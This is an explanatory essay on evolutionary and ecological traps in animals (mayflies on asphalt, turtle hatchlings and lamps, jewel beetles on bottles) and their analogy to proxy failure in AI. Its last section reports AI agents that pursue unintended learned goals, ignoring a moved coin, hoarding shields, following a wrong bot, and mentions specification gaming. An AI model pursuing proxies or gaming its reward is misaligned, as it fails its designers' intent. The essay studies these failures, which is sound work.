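# Evolutionary and ecological traps as an analogy for proxy failure in AI

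## What is an evolutionary trap, and how does one form?

An evolutionary trap occurs when an animal follows a cue that used to lead to a good outcome but, after a change in its environment, now leads to harm, even though better options remain. A cue is a feature the animal can perceive, such as the density of shrubs on a hillside, and uses to judge something it cannot observe directly, such as how many of its young would survive there. When the choice is about habitat, ecologists call this an ecological trap, which is the older idea. Well-known examples of evolutionary traps include newly hatched sea turtles that crawl toward beachfront lamps, male jewel beetles that try to mate with beer bottles, and mayflies that lay their eggs on asphalt. The concept is used mainly in conservation biology, as one possible reason why a species declines in a landscape that still contains good habitat.

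Evolutionary traps might interest researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), who also rely on measurable stand-ins for what they want. They have named two ways this can fail. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In goal misgeneralization, a trained system competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations even though its training reward was correct. The comparison may also apply to products that companies tune to hold people's attention, since these products can exploit the cues people rely on.

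### Why animals choose by cues

A female frog often leaves the pond after laying her eggs, so if the pond dries out early and the tadpoles die, she never finds out. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* uses this example to explain why experience may teach an animal nothing. Animals lack important information about many choices that affect their fitness, meaning their success in surviving and reproducing. A bird, for example, settles in spring, when it can see the leaves but not the insects that its chicks will need weeks later. *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence* (Robertson and Hutto, 2006) explains that animals have to assess habitat indirectly because the factors that decide their success may not be apparent in time.

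The cue therefore serves as a proxy for fitness, which the animal cannot perceive. Ecologists call its behavior a "choice" whether or not the animal is conscious of choosing. Birds that settled among fresh green leaves raised more young than birds that did not, so the preference spread. But selection could favor the preference only because green leaves and insects occurred together where those birds lived. In the lecture notes *Applied Evolutionary Ecology Part 2*, Noonan calls the resulting decision rules "Darwinian algorithms" and stresses that they are only as complex as normal circumstances require. A rule that provided for every contingency would make an animal react to noise.

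Even a reliable cue sometimes misleads. A bird that chooses a wood for its green leaves may have the bad luck to settle there in a poor year for insects. It is in a trap only if something has broken the connection between leaves and insects, so that the same choice keeps failing.

### From duck islands to a general concept

The idea goes back to *Ducks Nesting in Association with Gulls* (Dwernychuk and Boag, 1972), a three-year study of ducks that nested among gulls on the islands of Miquelon Lake, Alberta. The gulls kept other egg-eating birds away, and Dwernychuk and Boag estimated that more than 90% of the eggs would have hatched without the disturbance from their own trapping and handling. But duckling deaths, concentrated in the first week after hatching, rose with the number of gulls, and survival fell to zero as a colony approached 500 pairs. *Ecological traps in bees and butterflies*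 (Horstmann, 2021) retells the likely explanation, which is that the ducks' original cue was terns, which also drive off egg predators but leave ducklings alone. The ducks may have imprinted on terns, or they may not have told terns and gulls apart. That part is conjecture, though it fits the pattern of eggs surviving among the gulls and ducklings dying.

Gates and Gysel (1978), in *Avian Nest Dispersion and Fledging Success in Field‐Forest Ecotones*, applied the phrase to the boundary between field and forest. They mapped the nests of 21 songbird species in Michigan over two seasons and found more than half of them within 15 meters of the boundary. The farther a nest was from the boundary, the more young left it alive. Predators and cowbirds, which lay their eggs in other birds' nests, caused most of the losses. The proposed cause, as Weidinger (2000) summarizes it, is that dense vegetation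 at an abrupt edge looks like a place with nest sites and food. Gates and Gysel added that people had made these edges recently, so the birds had perhaps not evolved to cope with them. Unlike on the duck islands, the birds' shared preference helped make the edge dangerous, because the large number of nests there was part of what drew predators.

Both of these studies concern where an animal breeds. In *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002) observed that the same mechanism can also mislead animals when they use cues to decide when to migrate, what to eat and with whom to mate. They introduced the term "evolutionary trap" for the whole class and kept "ecological trap" for poor choices of habitat. Noonan's examples include yellow-bellied marmots and male southern toads. The marmots time their emergence from hibernation by air temperature, which at high altitude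 no longer matches the date when the snow melts. The toads recognize a receptive female partly by her stillness, and they try to mate with toads killed by cars.

### Disputes over the definition

Ecologists disagree about whether the definition of a trap should require population decline. According to Horstmann, Gilroy and Sutherland would use the term only when the population's overall growth rate turns negative. Robertson and Hutto insist that a trap is defined by individual behavior. They have the better case, because whether a population shrinks depends on much besides the mistaken choice. In the model in *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* (2012), traps that form when existing habitat degrades are more likely to promote extinction than traps that form when a new kind of bad habitat appears, and rapid evolution may save many populations.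 An individual could make the same error in all of these cases. Schlaepfer and colleagues warn that a population may go extinct if it falls below a critical size before it adapts, but because extinction is only a possible consequence of a trap, it is a poor test for one.

Sudden human disturbance is typical of the traps that worry conservationists, but the mechanism does not depend on it. Schlaepfer and colleagues wrote of environments that humans had altered suddenly, and this has become the usual understanding. But Horstmann points out that the founding case had a natural cause, since gulls changed the islands. Noonan grants that, from a purely evolutionary perspective, a trap does not differ fundamentally from any natural disturbance; human changes stand out because they generally happen faster. Robertson and Hutto do not even require the change to be recent. If the bad habitat covers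 only a small part of the landscape, it harms the population so little that selection against the preference stays weak, and the trap can last. Robertson and colleagues (2017) also describe how people can set evolutionary traps on purpose to control pests.

Researchers also differ in how broadly they use the term. Robertson and Blumstein (2019) reserve it for the most severe cases, in which the worst options carry the cues that once signaled the best results. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* applies it much more broadly, including to animals that avoid good food or waste effort on something harmless. ProSocial World (2024) treats traps as a subtype of evolutionary mismatch, the broad term for traits that suited a former environment but suit the present one badly. Researchers usually use "mismatch" when discussing humans, and *Evolution of the polycrisis* suggests that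 this may have led them to look less closely at the particular cues that keep people in harmful patterns.

### Three mechanisms and two kinds of trap

Schlaepfer and colleagues described two ways a trap can form, which Noonan's notes reproduce. A cue may stay the same while the outcome that used to follow it changes, or a new object may resemble the old cue closely enough to trigger the same response. Responding to resemblance is often useful. *Comparative cognition for conservationists* notes that prey flee from unfamiliar predators that look like familiar ones. But the same tendency leads turtles and seabirds to swallow plastic that resembles their food in color, shape and motion.

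Robertson and Hutto restate these routes as three mechanisms. A habitat can become more attractive while its quality stays the same, lose quality while staying just as attractive, or become more attractive and lose quality at the same time. They illustrate the mechanisms with two imaginary cases.

Suppose an animal judges habitat by the density of shrubs. Habitat X has few shrubs and is poor, while habitat Y is better. A restoration program then plants shrubs in X until it looks like Y, without making it a better place to live. Animals now settle in X as readily as in Y, and those in X do worse. Robertson and Hutto call this an equal-preference trap. If the program keeps planting until X has unnaturally dense shrubs, the animals will prefer X, which makes it a severe trap. Robertson and Hutto expect severe traps to do more harm to a population, because they draw animals out of the good habitat.

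The other case concerns an insect-eating bird that settles where the vegetation looks fresh and green. Forest managers spray part of the forest with insecticide, so birds that settle there find too little food later in the season. The spray does not change how the leaves look, and the birds choose sprayed and unsprayed patches equally often. This is an equal-preference trap. If the spray also made the leaves glisten, so that they seemed fresher than any natural leaf, the birds would prefer the sprayed patches and the trap would be severe.

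A loss of quality alone can also produce a severe trap. The birds in the example are indifferent because the sprayed and unsprayed patches were equally green before spraying. If the managers had sprayed only the greenest forest in the region and made it worse than the rest, the birds would have kept preferring it, which is a severe trap by Robertson and Hutto's definition.

Something close to the shrub case happened in western Oregon, where restoration workers planted seasonally flooded prairie with the only host plant of a local butterfly, *Lycaena xanthoides*. According to Horstmann, exotic grasses largely hide the plant on drier ground, but it stands out in the restored wetland. The butterflies fly when there is no flooding and probably cannot tell which plants will later be under water. They laid eggs more often on the conspicuous plants, and laid more of them there, although those eggs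 were only about one-seventh as likely to survive as eggs on the overgrown plants outside the flooded area.

The unnaturally dense shrubs and the glistening leaves are examples of a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated version of a natural cue that draws a stronger response than the natural one. Asphalt seems to be one for mayflies, which find water by the way it polarizes light. A supernormal stimulus can make a bad option more attractive than the best natural one, whereas a faithful imitation would only make it equally attractive. But exaggeration alone does not make a trap, because an animal that preferred extra shrubs would be choosing well if they really did mean more surviving young. A trap can also form without exaggeration, as in the forest where ordinary-looking leaves attract birds.

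### Traps as errors of signal detection

It may seem odd that an animal should respond most strongly to something that its ancestors never met. Signal detection theory, a mathematical treatment of decisions based on noisy signals, explains why this is to be expected. Trimmer, Ehlman and Sih (2017), in *Predicting behavioural responses to novel organisms*, set out the standard version. There are two possible conditions and two possible actions, and the strength of the cue varies around a different average in each condition. The animal does best by acting one way above a certain cue strength and the other way below it. For an animal that decides whether to approach an item, this threshold is the cue strength *x* at which

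p(*x* | good) / p(*x* | bad) = (share of bad items / share of good items) × (loss from approaching a bad item / gain from approaching a good one).

The left side is how much more likely a good item is than a bad one to produce a cue of exactly that strength. If good items are scarce, or mistakes are very harmful, the animal should respond only to a stronger cue. *Enhancing the ecological realism of evolutionary mismatch theory* (2021) extends the theory to animals that can approach, avoid or ignore what they meet, which lets researchers distinguish severe traps from moderate ones.

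A hypothetical example shows how a sound rule becomes a trap. Suppose good and bad items are equally common, and cue strength is normally distributed with a mean of 2 for good items, a mean of 0 for bad ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. (Trimmer and colleagues use the same means and spread for dangerous and safe situations.) Approaching a good item scores +1, approaching a bad one scores −1, and staying away scores 0. The right side of the equation is then 1, and the best threshold is 1, halfway between the means. An animal that approaches whenever the cue exceeds this threshold approaches 84% of the good items and 16% of the bad ones, and gains an average of (0.84 − 0.16) / 2, or about 0.34, per encounter.

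In this world a stronger cue is always a better sign. The ratio on the left side of the equation is e^(2*x* − 2), which is 1 at the threshold, about 7 at a cue strength of 2 and about 400 at a cue strength of 4. But the animal meets a cue stronger than 4 only about once in ninety encounters, so selection has hardly ever tested the rule on the cues where the ratio is highest.

Now a new kind of harmful object appears, with cue strengths around 4 and the same spread. Approaching one has a payoff of −1. The animal approaches these objects 99.9% of the time, more often than it approaches anything good. Once they make up more than about 25% of encounters, it loses on average. The table shows what happens when the animal becomes more cautious by raising its threshold.

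| Rule | Approach rate, good items | Approach rate, old bad items | Approach rate, new objects | Average payoff in the old world | Share of new objects at which the rule breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach above 1 | 84% | 16% | 99.9% | 0.34 | 25% |
| Approach above 2 | 50% | 2% | 98% | 0.24 | 20% |
| Approach above 3 | 16% | 0.1% | 84% | 0.08 | 9% |
| Approach between 1 and 3 | 68% | 16% | 16% | 0.26 | 63% |

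With a threshold of 3, the animal rejects most of the good items but still approaches 84% of the new objects. Raising the threshold makes matters worse because the good items have lower cue values than the harmful ones, so the animal rejects them first. It also needs an upper limit. If it accepts only cues between 1 and 3, it at least breaks even until new objects reach about 63% of encounters.

In the old world, however, the upper limit lowers the average payoff from 0.34 to 0.26, because some good items have cues stronger than 3. It raises the average payoff only when new objects exceed about 9% of encounters. Selection in the old world would have removed the limit, so an animal without one is not badly designed for the world it evolved in. This is the point of Noonan's remark about rules that are only as complex as they need to be.

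An upper limit also helps only against objects with exaggerated cues. If the new object's cues lay around 2, exactly like those of a good item, the threshold rule would break even at about 29% and the rule with an upper limit at about 28%. No rule based on that cue alone could tell the new object from a good item.

Trimmer and colleagues reach a similar result for the opposite mistake, in which prey flee from harmless newcomers, such as ecotourists, that look like predators. In each period of their model, an animal either forages and gains a unit of energy reserves or hides and loses one, and it reproduces when it has saved enough. Prey that keep their old thresholds for hiding hide too often. They never starve, and the newcomers never kill them, but they die sooner because low reserves force them to forage when real predators may be near. In one set of calculations, with a 22.5% chance of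 meeting a newcomer, expected reproductive success fell by about 75%. Even after the thresholds had evolved to suit the new conditions, the loss was more than 60%. Learning would help mainly if it enabled the prey to tell newcomers from predators, for instance by sound or smell. The model also predicts heavier losses for prey that made few mistakes before the newcomers came because they could easily tell safe situations from dangerous ones.

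## How strong is the evidence for the famous cases, and how do animals escape?

Researchers set the payoffs in a model, but in the field they have to measure both what animals prefer and how the animals fare after choosing it. Few of the early studies that ecologists cite as evidence of traps measured both.

### What counts as proof

Robertson and Hutto set three conditions for proving an ecological trap. The animals must prefer one habitat to another or, in an equal-preference trap, settle in both equally readily. Researchers must measure survival, reproduction or a reasonable substitute in each habitat. Finally, the animals must do worse in the habitat they chose than in another available habitat.

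Preference is the hardest of these to establish. A high density of birds in a wood does not show that birds prefer it, because dominant birds may have taken the best territories elsewhere and forced the others into it. Experiments that offer animals both options at once give better evidence. Researchers can also observe which habitat migrants fill first, where dominant individuals settle, and where animals return year after year.

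Robertson and Hutto searched the literature from 1969 to 2005 and found 45 papers that reported an ecological trap or that other authors cited as showing one. Only eight contained a reasonable measure of preference. Eighteen relied on density instead, and five used artificial nests, which can show where predators strike but not where a bird would have chosen to nest. Neither founding study had a reasonable measure. Dwernychuk and Boag did not measure the ducks' preference, and Gates and Gysel inferred the songbirds' from nest density. Many of the 45 studies had other aims, so the lack of good preference data does not show that the traps did not exist.

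Of the eight papers that measured preference, five also showed that the animals did worse where they settled. Robertson and Hutto rated the evidence as strong in the three of those five that had replication and weak in the two that did not. The remaining three papers include a study of goldeneye ducks, which preferred nest sites near the shore and the forest edge but suffered no detectable harm there.

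| Animal | Trap | Evidence of preference | Harm | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayflies | Asphalt roads | Choice experiment | All eggs die | Strong |
| Dragonflies | Pools of crude and waste oil | Choice experiment | Adults stick to the oil and die | Strong |
| Indigo buntings | Clearings with a lot of forest edge | Older males settled there and returned more faithfully | Fewer young | Strong |
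| Blackcaps | Plantations of exotic black locust trees | Arriving birds settled there first | Predators destroy more nests | Weak |
| Chestnut-collared longspurs | Fields of an exotic plant | Males arrived no later than on native prairie | More failed nests, slower-growing chicks | Weak |

The longspurs are the only equal-preference trap in the table. The evidence for equal preference is that researchers found no significant difference in arrival dates, but a small study can easily miss a real difference.

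Even a study that meets all three conditions usually covers only part of an animal's life. Only one of the 45 papers estimated both adult survival and reproductive success. A bird that raises fewer chicks in one habitat might live longer there, and Robertson and Hutto caution that a short-term loss does not prove a lifetime loss.

### What later research has added

In their review *Ecological traps* (2016), Hale and Swearer criticized most studies for covering only a few habitat patches close together. Such studies can show that animals choose badly, but conservation managers also need to know whether those choices are shrinking the population.

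The number of well-supported cases has grown. In *How to disarm an evolutionary trap*, Robertson and Blumstein searched for traps of every kind and identified 594 papers. They counted only studies of species whose extinction risk the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) had assessed. Forty-three papers, covering 100 species, showed that animals chose a worse option at least as readily as a better one and measured the effect on survival or reproduction. The ratio of 43 in 594 can't be compared directly with the earlier 5 in 45, because the newer search included every article that cited, or was cited by, three central papers on traps, whether or not it reported a trap.

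About 53% of the trapped species were threatened with extinction, compared with 12% of birds, 20% of mammals and 41% of amphibians overall. But scientists often study rare species for other reasons, so they may notice more traps among them, as Robertson and Blumstein acknowledge. They add that the evidence that traps threaten whole populations comes almost entirely from simulations. There are a few field cases. One trap wiped out a population of Edith's checkerspot butterfly, and another destroyed one of the last two populations of the Be'er Sheva fringe-fingered lizard after people planted trees that gave predators a perch.

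Some recent field studies are much larger or distinguish more carefully between traps and other causes. Courtois, Garant and colleagues (2021), in *Nonideal nest box selection by tree swallows breeding in farmlands*, followed birds in 400 nest boxes over ten years. *Detecting ecological traps in human‐altered landscapes*, a two-year study of thick-billed longspurs in Montana, compared when the birds settled in crop fields and on native prairie. If the birds move into the crops only after the prairie has filled up, poor breeding there isn't evidence that they mistakenly prefer crops.

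### Beetles on bottles

Robertson and Hutto's 45 cases included neither the jewel beetles nor the turtle hatchlings, and the beetle study would not have passed their test. In September 1981, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz were looking for insects near Dongara, Western Australia, when they found a male beetle trying to mate with a squat brown beer bottle. Males fly a meter or two above the ground looking for the large, flightless females, according to Australian Geographic's *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle*. The bottles were golden brown like the females, and small bumps near the base resembled the dimples on a female's body.

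WGBH's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013) quotes Gwynne and Rentz's 1983 field note. They laid four bottles on open ground, and within 30 minutes two of them had attracted beetles. Six males in all mounted the bottles and stayed until the researchers removed them. Another male held on to a bottle while ants bit his genitals.

The trial offered the males bottles but no live females. It showed that a bottle can trigger mating behavior and hold a male's attention, but not that he would choose the bottle over a female. Robertson and Blumstein nevertheless cite the 1983 note when they write that males mobbed bottles and ignored fertile females nearby. Such a preference is plausible because the bottles exaggerate the female's size, but testing it would require offering both. The trial also did not measure how many matings the males lost.

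Accounts of what happened next conflict. WGBH reports that the bottles harmed the beetle population and that brewers removed the bumps for the beetles' sake. Mitchell (2016), in *Fluoro orange the new red light symbol for randy beetles*, describes the brewers' motive as a rumor and reports that the bottles did not seem to threaten the species, since vast areas of bush had no bottles. Sources also disagree on the beetle's name. Robertson and Blumstein, like Australian Geographic, call it *Julodimorpha bakewelli*. But Weir (2008), in *Julodimorpha saundersii Thomson, 1879*, reinstated the western beetles as a separate species, *J. saundersii*, and identified it as the one in the bottle papers.

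### Hatchlings and lamps

Sea turtle hatchlings emerge from the sand at night. On a dark beach, they find the sea by the glow of the sky above it and the reflection on the water. Lamps on buildings and streets can be brighter than this glow, so the hatchlings crawl inland, where exhaustion, dehydration, predators or human activity kill them.

This is stronger evidence of a trap than the beetle trial, because the hatchling turns toward the lamp even though the sea, the better option, is still available. A hatchling that keeps crawling inland is unlikely to survive. The harm to a population is harder to judge, because it depends on how many nests lie near lamps and what share of the hatchlings head toward them.

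Robertson and Blumstein cite research by Blair Witherington (1992), which found that lamps also deter adult female turtles from coming ashore to nest. The light makes a good beach seem bad. Conservation biologists call such a beach an undervalued resource.

### Mayflies on asphalt

The evidence for mayflies is the strongest of the three, and it involves the polarization of light, which people barely notice. Light waves vibrate at right angles to their direction of travel. In direct sunlight they vibrate in all such directions, but a smooth surface like water reflects horizontal vibrations more strongly than vertical ones, so the reflected light is at least partly horizontally polarized. For most of evolutionary history, water was the main source of such light on land, and insects that breed in fresh water evolved eyes that detect it.

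Natural water polarizes about 30–80% of the light it reflects, according to *Susceptibility to ecological traps is similar among closely related taxa* (Robertson, Keddy-Hector and colleagues, 2018). Asphalt, glass buildings and solar panels commonly polarize 95–100%. Dark, smooth surfaces polarize light most strongly, so a dry black road can look more like water to an insect than a stream does.

Kriska and colleagues (1998) ran choice experiments in the field to test whether mayflies prefer asphalt to water. Theirs was one of only two of the 45 studies to use randomization. Robertson and Hutto report that, in these experiments, some types of asphalt could attract mayflies much more strongly than the surface of a pond or stream. Eggs laid on asphalt cannot hatch, so a female that lays there loses her whole clutch. Asphalt therefore meets all three conditions and is a severe trap.

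A later experiment by Robertson and colleagues shows that aquatic flies' attraction to polarized light grows with the strength of the cue. The researchers set out trays of salad oil, painted in five shades from white to black, beside five tributaries of the Hudson River. The trays polarized 16%, 28%, 51%, 87% and about 99% of the light they reflected. The 28% and 51% trays resembled natural water, while the two darkest polarized more light than natural water does. Over three evenings at each site, the researchers moved the trays every 20 minutes so that position would not bias the results, and they caught 6,720 flies. In all seven families common enough to analyze, trays that polarized more light caught more flies.

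Two of the families, biting midges and long-legged flies, were slightly less common in the black trays than in the dark gray ones. These flies may have an upper limit on how much polarized light they accept. But the dark gray trays also polarized more light than natural water does, so any such limit would be too high to keep them off many artificial surfaces.

### Escape by evolution

If animals differ in how strongly they respond to a misleading cue, and their offspring inherit the difference, selection will favor those that respond less. Whether this happens in time depends partly on how the trap arose.

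A simple calculation, separate from the model in *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps*, suggests one reason why degraded habitat was more dangerous there than added trap habitat. In this example, an adult in good habitat leaves an average of 1.5 offspring that survive to breed, and an adult in a trap leaves 0.5. The animals cannot tell the two habitats apart, so they spread evenly over both. If 50 of 100 hectares of good habitat degrade into a trap, half of the animals live there and the average falls to 1.0, just enough for the population to replace itself. If 50 hectares of trap are instead added to the original 100, only a third of the animals live in the trap and the average is about 1.17. Degradation also leaves only 50 hectares of good habitat instead of 100, even if the animals later evolve to avoid the trap completely.

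A severe trap creates strong selection against the preference but leaves the population less time to respond. In *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps*, Hale, Treml and Swearer (2015) modeled a network of local populations linked by migration. Traps did the most damage when they made up a large share of the habitat, greatly reduced fitness and were highly attractive.

How animals acquire their preferences also affects how easily they escape a trap. *Trapped by habitat choice*, which reports an evolutionary experiment, compares inherited preferences with preferences that animals form for the habitat where they grew up. Traps based on inherited preferences can be very stable because those preferences change slowly. If early experience shapes the preference, a few animals that settle in the good habitat by mistake can start an escape. Their young grow up there, prefer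 it and reproduce better than the animals still in the trap.

### Escape by learning

An animal can learn to escape a trap within its lifetime, but only if it survives its mistake and connects the result with the choice that caused it. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* divides this learning into four steps: perceiving the cue, responding to it, experiencing an outcome and adjusting. Learning can fail at any step. In murky water, for example, fathead minnows do not see a new predator well enough to learn about it.

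Some traps give an animal only one chance. A toxic meal may kill it, or it may make a choice, such as where to lay its eggs, only once in its life. In other cases the feedback comes at the wrong time. A train can arrive too soon after the first warning for an animal to react or learn from the encounter. An illness may begin so long after contact with a sick companion that the animal does not connect the two. A frog that leaves her pond before it dries out gets no feedback.

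Even clear and repeated feedback may have little effect if the old environment was unpredictable. An animal that used to get variable rewards from a good option has reason to treat several failures in a row as bad luck and keep trying. Psychologists call this persistence the partial reinforcement effect. It helps an animal stay with a food source that is good on average, but it makes the animal slower to leave one that has permanently turned bad.

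Animals that wrongly avoid something good never sample it, so they never discover their mistake. Sampling is worthwhile only if the possible reward outweighs the risk. A predator that evolved among many poisonous prey species would therefore be unlikely to try a harmless new species.

An animal that survives a bad experience still has to apply the lesson to the right things. Northern quolls, small Australian marsupials, can eat a small cane toad, become ill and then avoid larger toads that carry enough poison to kill them. The bottle harms the jewel beetle mainly by wasting its time and energy. It is neither food nor poison, and the beetle would have to learn to ignore it.

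Learning can also lead animals into traps. Gannets learn to follow fishing boats because discarded fish give the adults an easy, immediate reward, even though this food is bad for their chicks. Copying others carries a similar risk. *Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss* describes young reef fish that rarely choose dead coral on their own but settle on it when adults of their species are there.

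### Escape with human help

People can make a trap less attractive, make it less harmful, block access to it or make the alternatives more attractive. Robertson and Blumstein give examples of each. Solar panels, like asphalt, attract egg-laying aquatic insects because they polarize light. Adding a non-polarizing white grid to the panels almost eliminated the attraction for three insect families. Street lamps on bridges draw insects from the river toward the road, where the asphalt polarizes the lamplight. Lamps at the base of the bridge keep them near the water, where they can lay their eggs successfully.

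Reducing the harm can help even if the animals' preference stays the same. Young African penguins look for food in cold water rich in chlorophyll, which used to be a sign of plentiful sardines and anchovies. Overfishing has removed many of the fish without changing the cue. Experimental fishing closures improved the survival and condition of chicks and raised the population's growth rate by up to one percentage point a year. But the South African population had been shrinking by 5.6% a year, so this gain would slow the decline but not end it.

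Florida's protection of sea turtles is the largest of these efforts. More than 83 coastal municipalities have adopted the state's lighting recommendations, and a power company has refitted over 1,000 street lamps. The new lamps give off longer wavelengths, which turtles see poorly or not at all, and shields direct the light downward. Robertson and Blumstein report a hundredfold increase in green turtle nests after these and other conservation measures.

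That increase is weak evidence that darker beaches saved hatchlings. The program began in the early 2000s and the nest counts come from a review published in 2014, but sea turtles can take decades to mature, so most hatchlings the program saved would have been too young to nest by then. Darker beaches may have attracted more adult females, and the other conservation measures may account for much of the rise. Counting how many hatchlings crawl toward the sea before and after changing the lamps would test the effect more directly.

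Managers have to identify a misleading cue before they can remove it, which is difficult when people cannot perceive it. Individual animals also differ in what attracts them, so a change that works for most may fail for some. A new object can also trigger the same response as the old one. Mitchell reports that rangers putting up road signs in Kalbarri National Park in 2015 saw dozens of male jewel beetles trying to mate with fluorescent orange safety equipment, although beer bottles had become scarce there and newer ones lacked the bumps.

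## Does an AI system that pursues the wrong goal fail in the same way as a trapped animal?

It depends on how the system came to pursue that goal. Sometimes training rewarded the right thing, but the system learned to follow something that merely accompanied it, and the two later stopped occurring together. This closely resembles what happens to a trapped animal. In other cases, the system has found a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. The resemblance is weaker here because this can happen without a change in the environment.

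### Proxy failure with and without optimization

During a campaign against rats that began in 1902, the French colonial government in Hanoi offered residents one cent for every rat tail. Residents handed in thousands of tails, but there were also reports of live rats without tails, and some people bred rats for the bounty. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) uses the case to introduce a general theory of proxy failure.

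In their terms, a regulator (the government) has a goal (fewer rats) and rewards or selects agents (the residents) according to a proxy (tails). Neither the regulator nor the agents have to be conscious. A regulator can be a population of peahens choosing mates, and agents can be habits competing within a brain. Pressure toward failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and they can produce it in ways that do not serve the goal, such as breeding rats. Failure does not always follow, because competition or selection acting on the regulator can limit this pressure.

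According to John and colleagues, a proxy can also fail without this pressure because it can reflect only a limited set of environments, those in which the organism evolved or the AI system was trained. Even a random change in the environment can make the proxy stop tracking the goal. But optimizing the proxy also steers the system toward situations where this happens. In Hanoi, for example, the bounty itself gave people a reason to farm rats.

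An evolutionary trap typically requires only a change in the environment. Mayflies use polarized light to choose where to lay their eggs, and some lay them on asphalt, but this doesn't cause asphalt to spread. Goodhart's law, by contrast, describes what happens when someone optimizes the measure. John and colleagues' table of examples includes school tests, peacock tails and social media clicks, but no evolutionary traps. They do discuss evolutionary mismatch, using the example of people who still gain weight easily, as if food might run out.

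Optimization can do harm even if the world stays the same. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two goods, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. The value of an outcome is *x* + *y*, neither can fall below 0, and limited resources require that 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. The best outcome has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Someone who can measure only happiness and maximizes it ends up with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty.

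Starting from 3 of each, the total can first rise from 6 to about 6.58 while there are spare resources. It then falls to 4.25 as each further gain in happiness requires a larger loss of beauty. But starting from 2 of each, the same policy raises the total slightly, from 4 to 4.25. So maximizing a proxy is not always harmful, even when it omits half of what matters.

Commentators on John and colleagues' article have disputed what counts as failure. One points out that it depends on whose goal we consider, since a drug habit harms the addict even though the addict's dopamine system is working as it should. The same commentator would not call it proxy failure when a signal merely becomes inaccurate, because the system producing the signal must also be adjusting to the one that relies on it, which rules out asphalt. This restriction is reasonable, but using the term more broadly does no harm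 if one also states the cause of the failure.

Another commentator denies that two of the ecological examples are failures. A peahen that mates with a showy male may have less healthy sons, but if those sons attract more females, she gets more grandchildren, so the tail is a good proxy for her reproductive success. Newborn marsupials that invest in strong arms to reach a teat first may develop less well later, but selection should balance the early advantage against the later harm. This objection applies less to traps, because ecologists define a trap by a loss of fitness compared with another available option. An AI system usually counts as failing when it doesn't do what its designers intended.

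### Which forms of Goodhart's law resemble traps?

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways optimization can break the relationship between a proxy and a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

In the regressional form, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so the highest score is usually due partly to error. If the goal and the error are normally distributed with equal variance, an option that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better than average on the goal. Every inexact measure has this problem. But the highest-scoring option is still the best choice on average, so this is not a trap. It is more like the bad luck of a bird that settles among green leaves in a poor year for insects.

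In the extremal form, which comes closest to a severe trap, a relationship that holds over the proxy's ordinary range breaks down at extreme values. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Asphalt misleads mayflies in this way because it polarizes light more strongly than natural water does, and the harmful objects in the signal-detection example work similarly. However, people created the extreme surfaces that the mayflies choose.

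Causal failure occurs when an intervention changes the proxy without affecting the goal. For example, a teacher can raise students' grades without teaching them anything. Robertson and Hutto's imaginary restoration program would be another example if its managers judged habitat by shrub cover. Because of the extra shrubs, the managers would wrongly think they had succeeded, and the animals would choose the wrong place to live.

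Adversarial failure involves someone with other goals, such as the rat breeders of Hanoi. Unlike beachfront lamps, pest-control traps fit this description, since whoever sets them can keep the bait that works best. Some traps fit none of the four variants. In the sprayed forest, for example, nobody has optimized the greenness of the leaves.

### Goal misgeneralization

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use the title term for failures in which the feedback is correct but consistent with more than one goal. They distinguish these from specification gaming, in which the designers rewarded the wrong thing, and from cases where a system simply breaks down in new situations.

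In the standard demonstration of an AI system pursuing the wrong goal, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent by trial and error on a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, its only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

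This happened much less often when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, and more random placement helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them throughout the level. They also found that the original agent earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or invisible, which suggests that it had been reaching misplaced coins mostly by accident.

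Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues resembles the choice tests that ecologists use. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, so it could identify the target by either color or shape. When they then offered it a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Only this new choice showed that the agent mostly followed color.

The match with an animal that follows an innate cue is close:

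| | Turtle hatchling near a lamp | CoinRun agent |
|---|---|---|
| Where the response formed | Dark ancestral beaches | Training levels with the coin at the right-hand end |
| What success required | Reaching the sea, and so fitness | Reaching the coin, the intended goal |
| What the response follows | The brightest light, the cue | The way to the right, the learned goal |
| What changed | People installed lamps | Researchers moved the coin |
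| Better option still available | The sea | The coin |

Parts of this comparison are in the literature. Langosco and colleagues point out that humans care more about food and love, which served as proxies for fitness, than about how many descendants they have. John and colleagues pair the environment in which an organism evolved with the environment in which an AI system was trained. The row-by-row comparison of CoinRun with a hatchling goes further than either paper does.

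An AI system can also cause the change in its environment that makes its learned behavior fail. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters in episodes of only 25 steps. Monsters were almost always present during these episodes, so shields were useful. In longer episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields it no longer needed and got fewer apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps did not make this mistake.

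In another case, an agent learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order. The agent followed the new bot and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its observations included the penalties it was receiving. Young reef fish make a similar mistake when they settle on dead coral because adults are there.

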